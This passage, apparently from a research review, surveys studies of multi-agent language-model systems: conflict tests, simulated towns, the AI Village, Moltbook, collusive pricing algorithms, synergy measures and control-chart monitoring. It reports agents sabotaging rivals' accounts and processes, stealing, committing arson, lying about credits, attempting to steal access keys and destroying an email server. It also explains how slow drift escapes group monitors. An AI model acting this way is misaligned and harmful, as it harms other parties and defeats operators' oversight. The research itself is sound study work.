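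On conformity, Huang and colleagues report that the majority's opinion prevailed in repeated discussions even when the moderator initially opposed it. When a prompt presented one agent as an authority, other agents followed that agent's plan over one that met the required standards, though the prompt itself partly encouraged this deference.

Anthropic tested groups of four Claude agents without an authority. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Those other groups did worse than chance, so their discussions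 usually failed to overcome the misleading shared facts. Although the facts were distributed in a way that could mislead the groups, the agents were not asked to withhold what they knew.

Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible orders, again using only Claude models. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Some agents disabled their rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, or disguised their own code as a rival's. The orders made conflict likely but did not call for these methods. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

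## Observations of agent populations that run for weeks or operate in the real economy

Controlled experiments with language-model agents end when the task is done or the rounds run out, so they can miss anything that takes weeks to develop, such as a feud or a false belief that passes from one memory file to the next. To observe these effects, researchers have left populations of agents running in simulated towns, on sites where agents use the real internet, and in markets where software already sets the prices.

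### Five towns that differed in their model

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents and more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and could choose from over 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and writing. The roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five towns. In each of four towns, a single model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, Gemini and Grok ran three agents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two each. Most of the models were cheap versions rather than their makers' best.

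The table gives the number of crimes (punches, thefts and fires) from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the number of survivors:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |

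The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did not take the actions they needed to survive. The Claude agents passed many laws, with 98% of votes in favour, and Emergence AI itself compares this voting to a rubber stamp.

The exact counts are unreliable. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues give 237 crimes instead of 352. Their figure includes an act of intimidation, which their definition of a crime excludes, and they give two different counts, 28 and 56, for the fires set by one agent, Flora. The towns rank in the same order with either crime total.

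The undisclosed number of runs is a bigger problem. The company says only that it ran each town "several times" and that the general outcome was the same every time. It published figures for one run of each town, which it calls representative. If it ran each town three times, an outcome with a 50% chance of occurring in any run would still have a one in eight chance of occurring in all three.

### What the rules invited

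Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more every few days by persuading the others that it has achieved something. It can also steal up to ten credits from another agent.

Agents must also maintain their "influence". The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, but also says that physical violence is criminal. It tells the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontation if necessary, and the intelligence specialist to "take what you can". According to its description, the arson tool is for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The prompt and the tool descriptions call these acts criminal or illegal, but the five articles of the town's original constitution forbid none of them. Akkil and colleagues say the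 criminal tools are there to create moral dilemmas.

The designers therefore provided the tools for the crimes, and the agents decided only how often to use them. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, nobody had provided a tool for box surfing. The Claude agents had every tool that the Gemini agents had, so the towns are fair evidence that models respond very differently to the same temptations, but poor evidence that groups of agents drift into crime when left alone. A town with plentiful energy, or one without the sentence about punching and influence, would have helped to separate the agents' own tendencies from the effects of the design, but the study included neither.

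In the most widely told episode, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The vote was recorded, but the diary entry is much weaker evidence of a motive, because the prompt includes a personality for each agent and an instruction to write down its thoughts and experiences.

### Did the Claude agents pick up bad habits?

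Emergence AI's boldest conclusion is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. It bases this on the mixed town, where Claude agents committed crimes that they had not committed when living only with other Claude agents.

The evidence for this is three acts by one agent. Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude, intimidated Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had by then burned down Kade's home twice. The other Claude agent in the town committed no such acts, and the two took 8,168 actions between them. In the all-Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. At its rate in the mixed town, it would have committed 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude town also committed no violations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but none of them had lost a home to arson.

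An agent that always retaliates after enough provocation would behave this way without having learned anything from its neighbours. It would follow the same rule in both towns but face different situations. To test this, an experimenter could give a single Claude agent a memory of two burned homes and see what it does, much as Flint Ashery and colleagues showed single agents different histories in the naming game.

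Grok agents changed in the other direction, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the calmer agents in the mixed town. They may be right, but Grok agents filled only three roles there, compared with ten in their own town. Agents running the same model can also behave very differently. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed three.

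According to Deepak Akkil in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread in the same way. But agents might also hug one another because they are at the same party. Experimenters could test for contagion by making agents give hugs at random moments and checking whether the recipients then hug others more often.

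Crime counts also leave out dishonesty. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against records of each agent's credits. The check confirmed only 12 of the 28 suspected cases in the mixed town, and some of the rejected cases were true reports of thefts and fires. The most common lie was an agent claiming to have no credits left and to be about to die without a gift. The Claude town had 18 confirmed cases, more than any other, against 4 in the Grok town. But the Grok town lasted only about four days, so the daily rates are similar, at 1.2 and 1. The counts also treat one lie told to five agents as five cases.

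### A year in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research project that tracks what AI can do, runs the AI Village. Each agent has a computer, a memory file, an email account and a place in a group chat. The agents spend one to three weeks on a shared goal, such as opening merchandise shops or reducing global poverty. Every few weeks, they can choose their own goals.

Kozobarich (2026) followed the Village as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. By August 2026 it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day, a 27-fold increase in daily agent-hours. The organisers also changed the models and the goals, so nobody can say which change caused a difference between the early Village and the later one. In Shaastra, Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, compared the Village to an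 ecosystem that an anthropologist can visit.

The most useful finding, which a short experiment would probably have missed, is that agents lose information when they summarise their memory. An agent decides what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions, and summarises the file when it gets too long. The lost information leads the agent to repeat work. A worse problem is that a summary can keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it. Suppose an agent notes that a bug is probably fixed, and each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the word "probably". After ten summaries, the chance that the word is still there is only about 35%. Without it, a later agent would read that the bug is fixed, have no reason to check, and might tell the others.

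Kozobarich reports that agents often catch such mistakes within a session, when they can still consult their action logs, but not after several rounds of summarising. To compensate for this, the agents write handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but then they fail to read them or to tell newcomers where they are, and learn the same lessons again. A tool for searching the Village's history has not fixed this. In TerraLingua, a simulated world that Kozobarich uses for comparison, written records likewise made knowledge more stable only when other agents reused and reworked them.

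These failures are more persuasive than the crimes in Emergence World because they occur without a prompt that invites them, but they depend on this particular memory system. The observations are also qualitative, with no count of how often a false memory led to a wrong action.

Some of the social behaviour is harder to interpret. While the agents were testing a video game they had built, one running on DeepSeek made itself the taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds. Shaastra describes it as having lost patience, but the log would look the same if the model were imitating impatient managers described in its training data.

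### Moltbook and the problem of who is posting

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people are supposed only to read, opened in January 2026. Within days, reports said that agents there had founded governments, issued currencies and started a religion. If true, this would have been emergence on a larger scale than any laboratory had produced.

Each agent on Moltbook has an owner, who writes its instructions and can tell it what to post. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that anyone could access the site's database, which listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only some 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site also could not check whether a post came from an agent or from a person with a simple script. If one owner gives 88 agents the same instructions and they all join a religion, that is closer to one decision than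 to 88 independent ones.

Even the genuine posts may repeat stories from the training data rather than show emergent behaviour. A commentary by Liverpool Hope University describes agents that set up markets in "digital drugs" (prompts written to alter another agent's identity or behaviour) and agents that tried to steal one another's access keys. It finds a mixture of both explanations, since the models have absorbed decades of science fiction about AI. Barrie and Törnberg raised the same objection to the naming game. The naming game's experimenters could answer part of this objection by changing the game and running it again, but nobody can rerun Moltbook with different owners.

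The attempts to steal keys matter whatever inspired them, because a stolen key gives the same access even if the idea came from fiction. For an operator worried about harm, the site is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when many people connect their agents, but it is very weak evidence of what agents would do without people.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, documents deliberate human influence on agents in a live laboratory. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents had lasting memories and real tools, and acted without a person approving each step. One agent destroyed its own email server to protect a secret, but it also refused more than a dozen versions of an attempt to slip it hidden instructions. Because the researchers were looking for failures, a study of this kind can show that a failure is possible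 but not how often it would occur among ordinary users.

### How pricing programs can keep prices high without agreeing to

Pricing algorithms can be studied without a simulation because shops, landlords and petrol stations already use them. The fear is that algorithms that learn separately might, without communicating, end up charging as much as a cartel would. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between firms, so this could be both harmful and legal.

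The simplest learner of this kind uses Q-learning. For every situation $s$ (say, yesterday's prices) and every price $p$ it could charge, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of its future profit. After charging $p$, earning a profit of $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[r + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent learns, and $\delta$, slightly below 1, sets the weight on future profit. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

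Suppose two petrol stations use programs that set either a high or a low price each day. If both charge the high price, each earns 5 a day, and if both charge the low one, each earns 3. If they differ, the cheaper station earns 6 and the other earns 1. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. But suppose both programs have come to charge the high price if the two prices were equal the day before, and the low price otherwise. A station that undercuts its rival then earns 6 today and 3 tomorrow, when both charge the low price. Its total of 9 is less than the 10 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Each program can learn this from its own profits, and neither would earn more by changing its rule.

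The example shows only that high prices can last once the programs have reached them. Two programs that always charge the low price are also stable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated Q-learners to find out which outcome they settle on. Each seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered the last round. The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0% (ordinary competition) to 100% (a perfect cartel).

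Two sellers typically ended up between 70% and 90%. In one representative setting, the average was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and had not merely failed to discover lower prices.

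The programs' behaviour took hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilise. At one round a day, that would take centuries, so real sellers would have to train their programs in simulation or use a faster method.

Other economists doubt that punishment is the main cause. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends heavily on how the programs learn. Programs that updated only the value of the price they had just charged kept prices high, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to competition. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin use simulated battery operators to argue that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. If too little exploration is the cause, better software might bring prices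 down by itself, whereas a learned punishment would survive better software and might even become more effective. Huang and colleagues' sellers, which ran on language models, also reached high prices in some runs, but after only ten rounds and with messages between them.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which first appeared in 2020, Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market, German retail petrol. Stations there have to report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. There is no public list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed abruptly at about the same time: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how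 fast it responded to nearby rivals.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might adopt it because they expect fiercer competition. The researchers therefore used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its individual stations, assuming that headquarters does not base its decisions on conditions around any one station.

In the 2020 version, adoption raised margins (the price minus the wholesale cost) as follows:

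| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations, on average | up 9% |
| No local rival | none |
| Two stations, one adopts | none |
| Two stations, both adopt | up 28% |

On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28% is a little over 2 cents. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without rivals. Where both stations adopted the software, margins began to rise only after about a year, as one would expect if the programs had to learn to keep prices high.

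The study did not observe the programs directly, so an abrupt change in pricing that it attributes to software might come from a new manager or company policy. Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the estimated effect too small, but the estimate could be too large if a brand introduced software and a less aggressive pricing policy together. The year's delay might also reflect people learning to use the software. The study cannot show whether the programs punish price cuts, which Calvano and colleagues were able to test by forcing a price cut.

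Later work offers explanations that don't require collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studies online retailers, some of which can change prices far more often than others. In its model, a slow seller knows that a fast one will match any price cut, so it has little reason to cut, and prices rise even though each seller is only competing. The simplest form of this explanation fits the German figures badly, because if it were right, one fast station in a pair should have been enough to raise margins. The explanation remains possible where both stations use software that responds automatically.

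In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim studied American apartment buildings. Rents rose more in booms and fell more in slumps in buildings that used pricing software, so the software made prices more responsive. Rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, even in buildings that did not. But many landlords had bought the same software, so this is a poor test of whether independent learners can coordinate. Regulators might need to treat shared software differently from independent learners that happen to coordinate, because a shared supplier can be sued, while no one is obviously responsible in the second case.

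### Finding causes in a population that is already running

The petrol-station study comes closest to an experiment because many local markets adopted the software at different times and some had no competition to begin with. Its sellers also had real money at stake, and no prompt assigned them a role. Financial markets have generated data for so long that some collective patterns are well established, even without an agreed cause. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) gives the example of large orders, which move the price roughly in proportion to the square root of their size. An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far, although no market rule requires this.

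Agent towns have run too few times to yield patterns like this, but unlike markets, they could in principle be rerun from a saved state. Emergence World stores every agent's memories and actions in a database, so an experimenter could copy the mixed town as it stood just before Flora first burned Kade's home, prevent the fires in half of the copies, and compare how often Kade steals in each half. Twenty such copies would give better evidence of whether norms spread than watching one town for another 15 days.

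The Village and Moltbook act on the real internet, so nobody can restart them from a saved copy. Their operators could still change one thing at a time for some of the agents. In the Village, for instance, a randomly chosen half of the agents could keep a separate list of unverified claims that they are not allowed to summarise. If those agents passed on fewer false beliefs than the others, the operators would have both a remedy and evidence that summarising causes the problem.

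## Measuring whether a group does more than the sum of its members

Agents that share a town, a market or a chat may be acting as a group or merely side by side. In most of the studies described so far, researchers decided which by reading logs or counting particular acts. Partial information decomposition is a way to calculate it. The method divides the information that the agents' behaviour provides about an outcome into information that only one agent provides, information that several agents duplicate, and information that appears only when their records are combined, which is called synergy. Synergy doesn't measure performance, so a highly synergistic group can still do worse than a single agent.

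### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The calculation starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is 0 if they are independent, and 1 bit if $Y$ is as uncertain as a fair coin toss and $X$ determines it.

Suppose each of the two warehouse robots now tosses its own coin to choose an aisle, and $Y$ is whether they meet. Knowing only the first robot's choice, $X_1$, still leaves a 50% chance of a meeting, so $I(X_1;Y)=0$, and the same holds for the second robot. Knowing both choices determines whether they meet, so $I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1$ bit, all of it synergistic. This is the exclusive-or function, a standard example of synergy. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010),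 which introduced the method, uses it too. If a camera recorded whether the robots met and both stored the footage, the bit would be redundant. If only one stored it, the bit would be unique to that robot.

In general, two sources give three equations:

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}\\ I(X_1;Y) &= \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1\\ I(X_2;Y) &= \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2 \end{aligned}$$

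The data give the three quantities on the left, but the right has four unknowns, so one of them has to be defined separately. The simplest choice, minimum mutual information, sets the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. For the coin-tossing robots both are 0, which leaves 1 bit of synergy.

The number of terms grows very quickly with more agents, because information may be available from any of several agents, or from either one agent or a pair of others, and so on. There are 4 terms for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. The data also become sparse. Ten agents with two possible states each have 1,024 joint states, and a game of a few dozen rounds can visit only a small fraction of them.

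### Three tests of emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about a relevant outcome. They describe three tests, all of which measure the information that a group's present state carries about its future.

The first, emergence capacity, examines two agents at a time, with their current states as the sources and their joint next state as the target. Researchers calculate the synergy for every pair and usually report the median. They don't have to decide in advance which group-level quantity matters, but the test misses any synergy that requires three or more agents.

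The second test needs a macro signal $V$, a single quantity that describes the whole group. The signal is emergent if it holds information about the agents' future that no individual agent's current state provides. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a group whose members are each in state 0 or 1. The rules tend to preserve whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and scramble everything else. Whether the number is even or odd now therefore predicts whether it will be even or odd next, although no single member's state predicts anything. This unique-information criterion is the most rigorous of the three, but it requires the full joint statistics of all the agents, which are rarely available.

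The third test, the practical score, avoids that requirement:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

The first term measures how well the macro signal predicts its own next value, and the sum adds up how well each of the $n$ agents alone predicts that value. If the group above keeps its evenness 90% of the time, the first term is 0.53 bits and the sum is 0, so the score is 0.53 bits. As Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Greater than the parts*, such a score needs relatively little data and does not depend on a particular definition of redundancy. A positive score is enough to establish emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it.

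A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that has it. Suppose each of ten agents also stores the same unchanging bit, and the macro signal consists of that bit and the evenness of the group, which the rules now preserve perfectly. The signal predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each agent predicts the same 1 bit, so the score is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the group has 1 bit of synergy.

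*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding back what the sum overcounted. In the example, the first step of the correction adds nine copies of the shared bit and gives the right answer, 1. In simulated flocks of ten boids that circled in tight formation, this step raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. In schools of ten real fish, it raised the score from −0.01 to 0.98.

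However, the correction depends on the definition of redundancy, and Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information. Suppose ten unrelated agents each repeat their own random bit, and the macro signal is the list of all ten bits. The uncorrected score is 10 − 10 = 0. Each agent predicts 1 bit, so minimum mutual information counts 1 bit as shared by all ten, and the correction raises the score to 9. A positive corrected score is therefore weaker evidence than a positive uncorrected one.

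### Ten agents and a hidden total

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the first and third tests to a guessing game that other researchers designed for people. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not know how many others are playing or what the others guessed.

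Agents that all reason alike will usually fail. If ten agents' guesses must sum to 137, ten guesses of 13 are too low and ten guesses of 14 are too high, so a group of identical agents swings between 13 and 14 forever. To win, three agents could stay at 13 while seven move to 14. Human groups solve the game by settling into complementary roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules of the game and a recommendation to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third prompt, agents kept their characters and were told to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group. Because agents were instructed to complement each other, complementary roles under this prompt are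 not emergent in the sense of behaviour that nobody specified. The experiment concerns emergence only in the sense of a group doing more than the sum of its members.

Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into two bins, high and low. The macro signal was the group's total error. To find out what scores would arise without coordination, Riedl recalculated them on shuffled records. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys stable roles. Another cut the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranged them, which keeps each round's guesses together but disrupts the order of events. Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that mechanically search for the midpoint and ignore one another.

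The table shows the main results. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a result this far above the baseline.

| | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical score above baseline (p-value) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | below 0.001 |

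Riedl concludes that groups have the capacity for emergence under all three prompts. The evidence from pairwise synergy is stronger than that from the practical score. Only 3.5% of groups individually had a significant practical score, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence from that score comes entirely from pooling the groups.

Contrary to what its wording suggests, the third prompt produced the weakest evidence of synergy on both tests. It was the only prompt under which three agents together predicted the group's next error better than the baseline, but the third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair predicted. This suggests the agents were aligned, with several carrying the same information about where the group was heading. Riedl also describes these groups as redundant. Riedl and Rosas later wrote that the prompt shifts groups "toward synergy dominance", which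 fits these results poorly. A separate statistical test found more lasting differences between agents with the persona prompt than with the plain one, and still more with the third.

### Does synergy help a group succeed?

The three prompts had similar success rates, so Riedl tested whether the measurements predicted success across groups. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27, and vice versa. This fits the guessing game, where agents that differ without tracking the group's error scatter at random, while agents that track it in exactly the same way swing back and forth together.

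The finding is suggestive, but it comes from a regression on a single task. Riedl randomised the prompts, not the amount of synergy, so some other property of a group could have raised both its measurements and its chance of winning. Harder targets also give groups more time to develop coordination before the game ends, so Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and used weights to account for the 23% of games that had already finished. A further test of whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

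Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 won between 51% and 75% of their games, depending on the prompt, and most tests showed signs of emergence. Groups running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% and mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, such as 8 being too low and 9 too high, because they overlooked that the other agents' guesses had changed. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurements with current ones.

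### What can go wrong with the measurements

Short records make unrelated variables look related. By a standard approximation, 20 rounds of pure noise would show about 0.32 bits of mutual information between a pair's joint state and its next joint state, but only 0.11 bits between one agent's state and the pair's next state. The difference, about 0.2 bits, would look like synergy. The practical score is biased downward instead, because it subtracts ten inflated terms. Riedl used only two bins, applied statistical corrections and subtracted the scores of shuffled records, which have much the same bias. These steps remove most of the bias.

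The choice of baseline matters more. When Riedl used three bins instead of two, the results for pairwise synergy reversed depending on what the analysis removed from the data first:

| Removed before testing | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's trend over time (p-value) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour of simulated uncoordinated agents (p-value) | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

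Riedl prefers the second row because it comes closer to isolating coordination, and attributes the 0.99 to sparse data. That may be right, but a result that reverses under a reasonable change of method is not yet a reliable basis for comparing prompts.

The amount of synergy also depends on how redundancy is defined. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in bay 1, 2 or 3. One robot can see only whether it is in bay 1, and another only whether it is in bay 2. Together, their observations always identify the bay. Williams and Beer's own measure, which compares the robots' information about each possible bay separately, gives 0.33 bits of synergy, while minimum mutual information gives 0.67. Riedl checked the results with both measures and calls minimum mutual information conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy, because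 each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy when the three mutual informations are fixed.

Both measures also give positive synergy where there seems to be none. Suppose two unrelated agents each repeat their own last move, and the target is the pair's next moves. Each agent's last move provides one bit about its own next move and nothing about the other's, yet both measures give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The emergence-capacity test has the same form, so it can count two separate habits as a group effect. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, proposed a different measure because they thought that Williams and Beer's did not fully capture redundancy. But Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that Williams and Beer's axioms cannot hold together with two further requirements,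 that no term is negative and that unrelated sources share no information about a plain copy of themselves. Riedl and Rosas accept that no measure is best for every purpose and recommend reporting at least two from different families.

Some choices of macro signal make synergy almost inevitable. Suppose ten agents never react to one another, and each one's guess has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous guess. Their total then also has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value. If the guesses follow a bell curve, the total predicts 1.20 bits of its own future, while the ten agents separately predict 0.61 bits of it in all, so the practical score is 0.59. This meets the technical definition of synergy, but it comes from adding up the guesses, not from any interaction. Riedl's macro signal is a total of this kind. Rearranging blocks of rounds can't show whether the synergy comes from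 coordination, because it disrupts each agent's own habits as well. A better baseline would shift each agent's record by a different number of rounds, which keeps the habits but removes the coordination.

Riedl also tried another macro signal, the main pattern of variation in the guesses. Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing the agents, the target and the time step on theoretical grounds, then showing that the result holds under alternative choices. This guards against picking whichever signal gives the best score, but a reader still has to consider what score the chosen signal would give for agents that ignore one another.

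Finally, synergy does not measure harm. A team of rescuers and a ring of thieves could have the same score. Some harmful group behaviour has no synergy. When all nine of Ezaki and colleagues' agents chose the same server every time, their choices never varied, so they carried no information. Sellers that match one another's prices carry mainly redundant information. Even the original warehouse robots, which share a coin toss and never meet, carry no information about meetings, while the uncoordinated pair carries a full bit. The measure is more useful for safety if the target is a harmful outcome, such as a missed sepsis case. High synergy would then mean that examining the agents one at a time cannot reveal when the harm will occur.

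### Measuring novelty over time

A group can be synergistic and still repeat the same behaviour forever. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated evolving populations, have long tried to measure whether a system keeps producing anything new. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) measures this by attaching a counter to each component of a population, such as a genotype. The counter goes up by one for each time step the component survives, and its value is the component's evolutionary activity.

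The same measures could be applied to a script library shared by a team of agents. If the library holds three scripts that are 10, 4 and 1 days old, its diversity is 3, its total activity is 15 and its mean activity is 5. Components can survive by luck, so Bedau and colleagues compare the real population with a "neutral shadow". Births and deaths in the shadow happen at the same times as in the real population, but the components that reproduce or die are picked at random. Survival is evidence that a component is useful only if it exceeds what occurs in the shadow.

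Bedau and colleagues sorted systems into three classes: those with no adaptive activity, those whose adaptive activity stays within a limit, and those whose adaptive activity grows without limit because useful components keep arriving and diversity keeps rising. They placed the fossil record in the third class. Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not show unlimited growth.

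Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, point out that a single component that never dies, such as one indispensable old script in the library, raises mean activity indefinitely even if nothing new appears. They also prefer to compare degrees of open-endedness, and consider it unproductive to sort systems into open-ended and not open-ended. Their toolbox separately measures change, novelty, complexity and ecology (the diversity that a population sustains). To filter out noise without running a shadow population, it counts only components whose descendants survive for a set time.

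Separating change from novelty is the most useful part for learning agents. A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors would score on change but not on novelty. The object-movement statistics in hide-and-seek could not show this difference. Measuring novelty requires a permanent record of everything seen before.

These measures have helped test ideas about what keeps evolution going. Dolson and colleagues report that Soros used an early version of their framework to test three of the conditions proposed for Chromaria and found strong evidence that change and novelty depend on each one.

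Applying the measures to neural networks is harder. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they work only for specific systems. Unlike a genotype, a policy that changes slightly with every update has no clear beginning, end or line of descent. The researcher must therefore decide when it has become a new strategy, and drawing finer distinctions will always yield more novelty.

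## Monitoring a running group and tracing the cause of a change

An operator has to judge whether something is wrong while the agents are still running, before the record is complete. A monitor can record how the group behaves when it works properly and raise an alarm when its behaviour differs. This causes false alarms when agents learn from their surroundings, because their behaviour ought to change. If a team follows the news, for example, answers that were right in March may be wrong by June, so a monitor that compares the two months will flag healthy behaviour. Widening the alarm limits prevents these false alarms but also hides real faults.

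### A control chart for a group of agents

Factories have long used control charts, which plot a measurement over time and signal when it leaves its usual range. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted them to groups of language-model agents. The procedure has four steps:

1. The monitor regularly asks every agent the same questions. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists.
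2. The monitor measures how much the answers differ between agents and between times. It then places each agent at each time as a point on a simple map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
3. It compares the whole cloud of points at each time with the clouds at other times, and reduces the result to a single number per time step, $S_t$. This is a macro signal for the group.
4. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the signal over a reference period, and raises an alarm if $|S_t-\mu| > k\sigma$.

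With $k=3$, a stable signal that follows a bell curve sets off a false alarm on about 0.3% of readings. A fixed chart sets its limits from one early reference period, while an adaptive chart sets them from the most recent readings, so the adaptive limits move with the group.

In the main experiment, five agents running on GPT-4o mini exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A fixed chart calibrated on steps 100 to 300 soon raised repeated false alarms. An adaptive chart with a window of 200 readings mostly stayed within its limits.

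Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a planted phrase in place of its real answers, eventually 75% of the time. When the agent reached this rate within 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When the agent took 800 steps to reach it, the signal mostly stayed within the chart's limits, but the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

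### Why slow drift escapes the chart

Suppose the signal rises by 0.01 standard deviations at every reading. It reaches the upper limit of a fixed chart after about 300 readings. An adaptive chart with a window of 200 lags about one standard deviation behind the signal, and the drift also widens its limits. The chance of an alarm therefore rises only from about 0.3% to 0.7% per reading. After 1,000 readings the signal has moved ten standard deviations, and the operator has seen perhaps seven alarms instead of the three expected without drift.

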